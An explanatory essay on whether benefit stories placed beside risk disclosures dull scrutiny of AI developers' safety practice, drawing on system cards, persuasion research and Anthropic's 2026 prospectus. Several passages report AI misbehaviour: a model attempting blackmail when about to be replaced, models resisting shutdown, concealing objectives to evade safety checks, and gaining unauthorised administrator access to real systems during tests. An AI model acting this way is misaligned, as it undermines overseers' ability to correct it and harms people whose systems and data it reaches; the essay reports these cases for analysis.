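# How Benefit Stories beside Risk Disclosures Affect Judgments of AI Developers

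## What does it mean to pair a benefit story with a risk disclosure?

Companies that develop large AI systems publish launch announcements, essays by their executives and, with most major releases, system cards, which report on a system's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Much of this writing describes the good the technology could do, for medicine, science or the economy, close to an account of the harm it could do. It is unclear whether the hopeful part makes regulators, journalists and the public less demanding about the company's safety work. Research on persuasion, drug advertising and investor documents is relevant, but there is little direct evidence on AI developers.

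Suppose that an invented company, Tarn, releases a model with this note:

> Tarn 2 proposes candidate drug molecules in hours rather than months, and we expect it to bring treatments for rare diseases to patients years sooner. In our safety tests, Tarn 2 gave usable instructions for making a toxic gas in 7 of 200 attempts, which is above our limit of 2. We have since added a filter, and the model is available from today.

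The sentence about drugs is a benefit narrative, a passage or campaign that describes the good a product does or may do. The sentences about the toxic gas are a risk disclosure, a company's statement of the harms its product could cause. In documents for investors, those harms include the losses shareholders could suffer. Pairing means presenting the two together, in one document or one release. Tarn would still be pairing them if it described the drugs in a launch video and reported the failed test deep in a system card on the same day.

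Pairing is separate from the labels some publishers use to show that AI wrote an article. Those labels concern where a text came from, and a human press officer could have written all of Tarn's note. Warnings to chatbot users are more similar to pairing. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four fuller accounts of AI's risks, each shown to a different group of people. The fuller accounts were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The study measured people's trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding whether to rely on it. Its participants were deciding what to do with a chatbot's answers, whereas a reader of Tarn's note is judging Tarn itself.

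### Three judgments about one note

A reader of the note may judge how dangerous the technology is, how trustworthy Tarn is, and how good its safety practice is, meaning what the company does to find, reduce and report risks. These judgments can easily differ. A reader could reasonably think Tarn honest and its model fairly harmless, but its safety practice poor. Seven bad answers in 200 suggest a more dangerous model than the reader might have supposed. Disclosing that figure counts in favour of Tarn's honesty, since the company could have kept quiet, and to some extent in favour of its practice, since somebody ran the test and compared the result with a limit. But it counts against the practice that Tarn added a filter and nothing in the note indicates that anybody repeated the 200 attempts with the filter on.

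Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) criticise the European Union's AI Act for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks.

Safety practice is probably the hardest of the three to judge from a developer's own documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests and found that all of them needed better examples of the test material and a more detailed list of the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without these, an outsider can't tell a hard test from an easy one. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the more basic request that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. A few outside bodies still try to judge safety practice. The Future of Life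 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on an independent review panel, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and three other developers failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades mostly reflect conduct, so a company could fail even if the model it sells is fairly weak.

### When benefits are relevant

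Benefits bear on whether a risk is worth taking. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss how a company or a regulator might set a limit on the risk it will accept. They count only harm as risk, and they bring in benefits as the key consideration when somebody chooses where the limit should go: greater benefits can justify a looser one. Shipping regulators have done this with numbers. They worked out from aviation how much benefit to society it takes to outweigh the risk of one death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. (Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.)

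So Tarn's drug molecules could be a good reason to tolerate 4 bad answers in 200 where the limit had been 2, but they are not evidence that the model gave fewer than 7 or that the filter works. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators have to check case by case whether a company's risk estimates are sound, and may need to produce their own because companies gain from low estimates. They also favour choosing limits before the estimates come in, since companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. For that reason, a benefit that a company first brings up after a failed test deserves some suspicion.

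The drug story bears on danger in one way. A model that knows enough chemistry to design medicines may also know enough to help with poisons, so the story should make a careful reader more worried. Readers who follow the affect heuristic, judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, would instead become less worried.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why a benefit story may not be evidence of sound safety practice. If 100 of 200 developers have sound safety practice, a reader who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that its practice is sound at 50%. If sound and unsound developers tell benefit stories equally often, say 90 out of each 100, then 180 developers tell one, and 90 of those are sound. Hearing a story, even a true and important one, should therefore leave the reader's estimate at 50%.

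Now let 90 of the sound developers and only 60 of the unsound ones tell a benefit story. Of the 150 storytellers, 90 are sound, and the belief rises to 60%:

P(sound | story) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

How much the belief changes depends on the ratio of 90 to 60, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Silence is evidence against a developer, because only 10 of the 50 developers that tell no story are sound. The belief that any one of them is sound should therefore drop to 20%.

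These percentages are invented, and it isn't obvious which way the true ratio leans. Every developer has a commercial reason to talk about benefits, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Richer companies might have both more impressive science to show and more safety staff, which would push it above 1. It could also fall below 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, explained that the company had said little about the upsides of AI partly because companies that do so can come off like propagandists, or seem to be distracting from the downsides. If careful developers hold back for that reason and careless ones don't, the 90 and the 60 change places and a benefit story should lower the belief to 40%. (Amodei gave this explanation at the start of a long essay about the upsides.)

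The same test applies to risk disclosures. Writing about the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a company would have published much the same document if it had released a deceptive AI, wrongly believing its checks sufficient. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the card's 120 pages should hardly change anyone's mind. A co-author of the card shared the worry but thought the evaluation had still supplied substantial evidence, because the team had also tested early snapshots of the models, and a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. That reply at least addresses the relevant question of what readers would have seen if things had been worse.

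### Level shift and loss of sensitivity

A benefit narrative could change readers' ratings of safety practice in two different ways. Suppose researchers write a second version of Tarn's note, in which outside testers repeat the 200 attempts with the filter on, get one bad answer and publish their method. This version shows strong safety practice, while the original shows weak practice. Each reader gets one of the two versions, with or without the drug sentence, and rates Tarn's safety practice out of 100. The ratings below are illustrative.

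| What readers saw | Strong practice | Weak practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosure only | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Benefit narrative added: level shift | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Benefit narrative added: dulled scrutiny | 78 | 62 | 16 |

In a level shift, readers become more favourable to all developers, careful or careless, but still mark Tarn down 30 points for the missing retest. The gap between their ratings of strong and weak practice measures their sensitivity to safety practice, and scrutiny is dulled when that gap shrinks. Researchers who showed people only the weak note would find a rise of 10 points in one case and 22 in the other, but could not tell from the rise alone whether readers had stopped noticing the difference between strong and weak practice.

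Research on misinformation has had the same problem. Many studies asked people to rate only false headlines and counted an intervention as a success if belief fell. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, objected that such an intervention might make people disbelieve everything. They recommend showing both true and false items and using "discernment", the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, as the main outcome. The test is then the difference between two discernment scores. In the table, this is 16 minus 30, or −14, for dulled scrutiny and zero for the level shift.

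Guay and colleagues also want researchers to look at the two parts separately afterwards, because the gap can change by the same amount for different reasons. In the table, strong practice gains 8 points and weak practice 22, so readers have mostly become more lenient toward the careless developer. Ratings of 56 and 40 would give the same gap of 16, but they would mean that readers had given the careful developer less credit. The parallel with headlines is imperfect because fact-checkers can sort headlines into true and false, whereas safety practice comes in degrees and there is no agreed standard for judging it. Much therefore depends on how researchers write the strong and weak versions.

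Psychologists of persuasion have long used a gap of this kind to measure how closely people attend to an argument, because attentive readers favour strong arguments over weak ones by a wider margin. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier experiment by Priester and Petty in which a speaker argued either for or against his own interest. People trusted the speaker more when he argued against it. They also scrutinised his argument less, as shown by a narrower gap between strong and weak arguments, chiefly among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Admitting a failed test looks like speaking against one's own interest, so Tarn's risk disclosure might reduce scrutiny by itself. An experiment on pairing therefore has to keep the disclosure the same and vary only the benefit story.

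Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke warn in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that differences between average ratings are affected by how readily people give high ratings at all. Under Bayes' rule, the gap can shrink even when a reader reasons correctly and treats both developers alike. If the ratings of 70 and 40 are percentage beliefs that practice is sound, a benefit story with the likelihood ratio of 90 to 60 should raise them to 78 and 50, which narrows the gap from 30 to 28. A two-point drop is therefore not evidence that the story made the reader less critical. But to get from 40 to 62, the reader would have to treat the story as much stronger evidence for the careless developer (a ratio of about 2.4) than for the careful one (about 1.5), and it is hard to see what would justify that.

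One alternative measure is the AUC, roughly the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen strong case above a randomly chosen weak one. The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a full briefing on misinformation did not significantly improve the average discernment gap, but a secondary comparison using the AUC just reached significance (up 0.042, p = .047). In *Beyond Belief* (2026), which tested language models rather than people, three of the interventions tried on one model produced a nearly pure shift in level. They clearly changed its general readiness to believe claims but changed its AUC by less than 0.005.

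### What scrutiny means for each audience

Ratings out of 100 are a proxy for people's actions, which differ by audience. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that readers of company reports need different information because they face different decisions.

For regulators, scrutiny means demanding evidence and imposing oversight where that evidence falls short. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, so it will be able to compare the companies' promises with their records. A regulator that is sensitive to safety practice would ask Tarn for the missing retest, and would have less to ask of a company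 that had already published one.

Journalists scrutinise AI developers by finding and reporting failures, including failures in safety practice. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and promoted it as leading common benchmarks, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published no system card, despite earlier commitments. Journalists also examine whether developers are trustworthy. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News raised the question of what the companies had to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity.

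Members of the public rarely see the evidence and cannot demand it. They mostly scrutinize developers by supporting or opposing oversight by others, and they may give a note like Tarn's very little attention. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's experiment in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* found that the quality of an advertisement's arguments mattered more to students who had a stake in the product, while celebrity endorsers mattered more to those who had none. A gap measured among casual readers may therefore understate what a regulator would notice. People's support for oversight can also change without their view of safety practices changing. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, links support for legal rules to whether people think current regulation goes far enough, which it links in turn to trust, perceived risk and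 the credibility of institutions. If a benefit story made AI seem less risky, some readers might want less oversight of Tarn without having thought about its tests.

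## Where do AI developers put benefits and risks in their own documents?

Tarn's note covered the drug molecules, the failed test and the new filter in three sentences. Real developers spread this kind of information across several documents, which different teams write for different readers. Someone who reads only one may learn about the benefits but not the risks, or the reverse.

Customers usually see the launch post first. The developer publishes it on its website on the day of a release to explain what the model can do and persuade people to use it. The system card normally comes out at about the same time. The developer's safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

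Company law accounts for two more documents, the public benefit statement and the prospectus. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' financial interests. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic's statements for describing effort rather than results. A prospectus gives potential investors a description of a company and its risks, and Anthropic filed one in October 2026.

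The meaning of "benefit" varies by document. A launch post mostly describes benefits to customers, such as faster programming. A public benefit statement covers benefits to people who may never use the product. A prospectus has to interest investors, so it presents benefits to the world partly as a reason to expect revenue.

### Launch posts and system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI arranged benefits and risks differently in their documents for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two now-older models released in May and August 2025, respectively.

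Anthropic opened its post on Claude Opus 4 by calling it the best coding model in the world. The post then presented benchmark charts, customer endorsements and new tools for programmers. One sentence near the end covered safety, mentioning extensive testing and stricter safeguards. By contrast, nearly all of the 120-page system card dealt with risk: misuse, help with biological weapons, attacks that hijack a model while it is operating a computer, and signs that the model might pursue its own aims.

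The card also reported that, in an invented office scenario, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs after learning that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. This finding later made headlines, but the launch post didn't mention it. In a third document, published the same day, Anthropic explained that it was applying stronger protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The release as a whole covered both benefits and risks, but they were spread across several documents, so a programmer who read only the launch post would have learned very little about the risks.

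OpenAI put more of the risk into the launch post itself. The post began with GPT-5's general ability, then covered coding, writing and health. Further down, it discussed false statements, deception, flattery of users and safeguards against biological misuse. In the passage on biological misuse, OpenAI explained that it was treating the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. Apart from that passage, OpenAI mentioned most of these risks while reporting improvements, such as that GPT-5 made fewer false claims than earlier models and flattered less. Telling readers about fewer false claims discloses, in a way, that AI models make things up, but it also promotes the product.

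OpenAI presented the same health benchmark results as a benefit of GPT-5 in one document and as a safety matter in another. In the launch post, which was for customers, it described GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions. In the system card, which was for specialists, it put the results among the safety evaluations, presumably because a wrong answer about a symptom can hurt someone.

The two companies' cards contain few benefit narratives in the sense used here, but they do contain test scores. By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it was placing a long chapter on the model's capabilities ahead of the chapters on safety. A high score on a programming test is good news about the product, even though it isn't a claim about medicine or the economy. A reader who starts at the beginning will go through dozens of pages of these results before reaching the first safety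 result. Researchers comparing "benefits" with "no benefits" would need to decide whether the scores count as benefits.

Far more people probably see a launch post, or a news story based on it, than open the card, which is one of many links on the launch page. The card may also be late or missing, as it was when Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Readers then learn about the benefits at launch and the risks later, if at all.

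### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

Two launches are a small sample. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. It treats related forms, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", as one concept.

| Concept | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 1,688 |
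| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 886 |
| Benefiting humanity | 1 | 18 | 18 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The totals in the last column are sums of the yearly figures. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that safety and risk dominate the company's public language, and that the company rarely uses the vocabulary of academic ethics. Their main interest was ethics, which appears in fewer than 4% of the articles.

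The table's rows are not comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI writes about danger many times as often as it writes about benefits.

An article can describe benefits throughout without using the phrase "benefiting humanity", as OpenAI's 2025 article on an AI assistant for clinicians at Penda Health probably does. The word "safe" appears in reassurances as well as warnings, so a claim that a model is the safest yet raises the count as much as an admission that it is unsafe. The figures are also raw counts, and OpenAI may have published more in 2023 than in 2022, which would raise the count in every row.

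OpenAI's article labels bear more directly on where readers find risks. Wilfley and colleagues found 38 news articles tagged "Safety", including 2 from 2022 and 13 from 2023. A separate tag makes safety material easier for regulators to find and for other readers to skip. OpenAI has also changed its labels over time. A 2023 essay on planning for advanced AI was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and later just "Safety". Someone would have to read the articles and mark the passages to measure how often a benefit and a risk appear on the same page, because counting words isn't enough.

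### Do benefits count in the decision to release?

A developer could reasonably let large benefits justify a looser limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues argued, if it chose the limit beforehand. The big developers' frameworks take a different approach. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a highly capable model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A likely cure for a disease does not loosen that requirement. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly matched required safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities.

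Both companies left themselves another way to relax their safeguards. They might do so if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, reasoning that this would then add little to the world's total risk. The companies base this exception on what competitors do and do not factor in the model's potential benefits.

Meta was more open about benefits. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, described weighing benefits together with risks as its general approach to developing and releasing advanced AI. But Meta also committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not find a way to reduce the risk. Developers revise these policies often, so anyone judging a particular release needs the version in force at the time. Even if a rule leaves benefits out, they can still influence the executives who apply it, since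 those executives also want the product to succeed.

Governments have begun to require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new one, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add:

- summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results
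- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took under their safety framework

These larger companies must also publish the framework and follow it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, through listed routes such as expert-level help with weapons. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer may include the public report in a larger document, such as a system card.

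The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, asks them to explain more of their reasoning. For models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead. This is close to AI Lab Watch's request that companies explain what would change their minds. But the public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

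Neither set of rules requires developers to describe the good a model will do, though the requirement to state intended uses comes closest. A developer that writes about cures in a system card does so by choice. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes, but ordinary advertising or securities law would cover an inflated claim about medicine.

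### The front of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 pairs benefits with risks on a much larger scale. The company was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and US law required it to list risk factors that could make the investment lose value.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begins presenting benefits on its cover, where it states the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally choose a majority of the directors. It refers readers to the risk factors, which start on page 26.

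The filing also includes a letter from the founders, and Turner (2026) quotes several passages from it in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The founders expect AI to speed up biology and medicine enormously, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and the major infectious diseases. They report that their own model has already helped discover a molecular machine that might one day help edit genes. They also write that people could use AI to design biological weapons, that authoritarian governments could use it to deepen repression, and that its economic value may cause more disruption than earlier technologies did. They concede that encouraging the good effects and guarding against the bad ones is somewhat in tension with a for-profit company's incentives.

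In one letter, the founders describe biology as a source of both cures and weapons. In a much shorter remark on safety practice, they say that Anthropic has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes, which are meant to block misuse while leaving good uses open. A reader can't tell from this whether the guardrails work, because a developer with weak ones could describe them in the same words.

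Elsewhere, the filing presents the benefits as a business opportunity. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* quotes the company's belief that AI's spread through the economy is among the largest opportunities in history to improve how people live and work.

### How much of the prospectus is about risk?

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors in the company's filing are 69,800 words long. Chakravorti puts the whole filing at about 240,000 words, so the risk factors make up about 29% of it. At 240 words a minute, the risk factors would take almost five hours to read and the whole filing nearly seventeen.

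Reports differ on how many pages of Anthropic's IPO filing cover risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, and the CBS News headline *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the same number. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives about 94 of roughly 300 pages, while the ABC News headline *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives 90. The blogger Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, counts nearly 100 of 409 pages.

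The page counts differ mostly in the total, perhaps because some people included the financial statements and exhibits at the back and others did not. Counts of 93 pages for the risk factors and 335 for the whole filing fit the word counts well, since they give about 750 and 716 words a page. Later versions have different page numbers. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the risk factors start on page 30.

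This is long by either measure. Meta's risk factors ran to 15,600 words when it went public, by Mills's count, and SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay. But those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words, so a company can write at length about risk without warning of human extinction.

Many of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary too. The company depends on a small number of large customers, might fail to keep key staff, and could face local opposition to data centres. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also reports that its spending commitments to suppliers of computing power had reached about $895.4 billion in the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic wrote 69,800 words about risk, which may lead people to overestimate how much it says about catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in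 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly.

### Danger and safety practice in the risk factors

The most quoted warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As Ortutay quotes it, the warning applies if developers build and operate such systems without enough safeguards and oversight. According to Nolan, Anthropic adds that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also warns that highly autonomous systems could do harm at scale with no human involved, and that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

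Anthropic's disclosures to investors about its safety practice are less quotable than these statements about the technology's dangers, but they matter more for the question of scrutiny. They include incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, as Mills recounts, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The incidents are evidence of both what the models can do and how Anthropic practises safety, because tests that should have stayed contained reached real systems.

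Other passages concern the company's ability to check its models. Anthropic says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan). The models may also do more work on their own than human reviewers can follow. They write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to detect it.

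Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop, validate and implement safety measures. In a passage that Carpenter quotes, it says it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened. Rijo reports that the amendment of 2 November added a statement, absent from the first filing, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, a threshold that brings extra safety rules.

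Most of the sentences are conditional (measures may lag, reviewers could fall behind). A careless developer could publish them at least as truthfully as a careful one, so by the reasoning about likelihood ratios they are weak evidence about Anthropic's practice either way. The account of the four models is stronger evidence because it is specific and could turn out to be wrong. The new sentence about the threshold is also fairly specific, since it ties the company's expectations to a definition in its own policy. Neither gives a test result next to a limit, as Tarn's "7 of 200" did. A system card is the better place to look for results of that kind.

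The audience also affects the content. As Chakravorti points out, harms appear in the prospectus as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus treats a catastrophe caused by AI partly as an insurance problem, because the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. An accident at another company matters because the backlash could hurt Anthropic's business. Harms that are unlikely to reach shareholders get less space. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing skills through using it.

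Anthropic's IPO filing lists the company's own concern with safety as a risk to investors. That concern could attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*), and Anthropic's public statements about the dangers of AI might be used against it in court. The offering went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

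### The turn to health care

Medicine became a prominent part of the public argument for AI during 2026. In August, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic was moving quickly in biology and medicine and hoped for "incredible results in the coming years", with some early signs within months. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly were building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory, and that Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug discovery spin-off, had recently raised $2.1 billion.

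Amodei went further in November, in a 42-minute video for prospective investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* quotes his prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He also spoke of an "age of miracles". A week earlier, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had predicted significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months.

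The wording is stronger in the video than in the prospectus. In their letter, the founders wrote of AI "potentially curing" these diseases and gave no date in the passages that Turner reproduces. In the video, Amodei said the diseases "will be" gone within ten years, although he also said "I think" and made the age of miracles depend on doing things right. Medical experts replied that AI could help a great deal but that the length of clinical trials alone ruled out complete cures in that time. The passage on medicine drew the most attention of any part of the video, according to TechSpot, and people who saw only that clip saw the stronger claim without the risk factors.

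Companies and commentators give different reasons for the campaign. The companies say they expect the cures to come. Amodei also argued in the video that the company that gets the risks right will have the "license to operate" that allows it to deliver the benefits, which implies that safety work earns the public's permission.

Commentators suspect other motives. A Wall Street Journal report cited by Bettelheim described the talk of health care as an attempt to shore up investors' confidence before the offering. Lloyd Price, a partner at a firm that advises on digital health mergers, called the industry's move "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" and a way to find new sources of revenue. The claims in the video seemed desperate to the biotech executive Rami Elghandour. Price and Elghandour are outsiders giving their opinions, and the Journal's account is reporting, not an admission by the company.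 A billion-dollar laboratory is a lot to spend on image alone, but a company can want cures, revenue and goodwill at once.

A developer's motive for telling a benefit story may not matter much to how the story affects readers. A sincere story about curing cancer could make people less demanding about safety practice just as easily as a calculated one.

Some of the most serious disclosures concern the same abilities as the campaign. Bettelheim notes in the same article that Anthropic put strict biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model after concluding that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone with bad intentions.

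### The companies' case for telling both sides

Anthropic's founders say in their letter that they set up the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If that is true, an account of only the dangers would leave out half the reason the company exists, and readers might fairly wonder why anyone was building the technology. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that fear is not enough to motivate people, who also need something to hope for.

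A better argument for including benefits comes from the design of safeguards. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would stop some people from making weapons, but it would also stop vaccine researchers from doing their work. To judge whether Anthropic's trusted access programmes are sensible, a reader needs to know who would lose what if the company blocked everyone. Benefits are therefore part of the evidence about safety practice, but only those that the safeguard affects. The same applies to a decision to release a model despite some remaining risk.

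This supports including both benefits and risks, but the case is much stronger for some benefit stories than for others. An estimate of how many legitimate researchers a filter turns away would help a reader assess the filter, but a forecast that cancer will disappear within a decade would not. Such a forecast also doesn't justify leaving a failed test out of the launch post.

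## Why might reading about benefits change how a reader judges risk?

A forecast about cures is not evidence of whether a company repeated a failed test. But psychologists have found that telling people about one quality of a thing can change how they rate another, and have proposed several mechanisms. Some would make readers of Tarn's drug sentence more lenient, while others would make them harsher or not affect them. The experiments were about nuclear power, wine and advertising, not AI developers.

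### One feeling for risk and benefit

People who use the affect heuristic judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that this is easier than weighing pros and cons. It would also explain why, in surveys, people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is safe. This pattern is puzzling because people would ban anything both dangerous and useless, so the riskier technologies that a society permits should tend to be the more useful ones.

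To find out whether one belief causes the other, Finucane and colleagues changed them one at a time. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power covered oil imports and the growing demand for electricity, and left out accidents and waste. (The paper gives the total as 213 students, although the sizes of its four groups add up to 219.)

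Many students changed their risk rating after reading a text about benefits, or their benefit rating after reading a text about risks, though the text gave them little logical reason to. After the low-risk text on nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. In 10 of the experiment's 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text had not covered moved in the predicted direction. Both exceptions were low-benefit texts. Across the 12, the correlation between the changes in the two ratings was −0.75.

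Individual students were less predictable. In about half of the 657 cases, a text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%. The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency that many students didn't show. When the other rating did change, it moved as predicted about twice as often as it moved the opposite way.

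Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The average changes on the ten-point scales were:

| What the text described | Change in the rating it did not cover |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk: −0.62 |
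| Low benefits | Risk: −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit: −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit: +0.74 |

Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points. Some of that drop may have come from rating the same technology twice. The analysis can't rule this out because it included no group that read a neutral text, and perceived risk also fell very slightly after the low-benefit text, where the theory predicts a rise. The high-benefit and low-benefit groups differed by 0.48 points, so a cautious estimate is that a benefit story lowers perceived risk by about half a point.

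It is less clear that feelings cause the change. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed this, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

The people in both analyses read about either benefits or risks, never both, which is a bigger gap for the question of pairing. The British half of the replication also included 192 people who received both kinds of information, but Efendic and colleagues excluded them because giving people both made it impossible to test the link they were studying. We therefore don't know from this work whether the half-point difference remains when readers also see a frank account of the dangers.

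Hurried readers may rely more on feeling. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, and about half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation within each student, the difference was smaller (−0.33 without the limit and −0.45 with it) and only bordered on statistical significance. If the result holds, someone skimming a launch post should be more prone to the affect heuristic than someone carefully reading a system card.

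### From a safe technology to a careful company

These people rated how dangerous a technology was, whereas scrutiny of Tarn concerns how carefully the company handles it. A simple formula can connect the two. Suppose that a reader's rating of Tarn's safety practice is a weighted average of an overall feeling about Tarn, F, and an assessment of the evidence, E, both out of 100:

rating = w × F + (1 − w) × E

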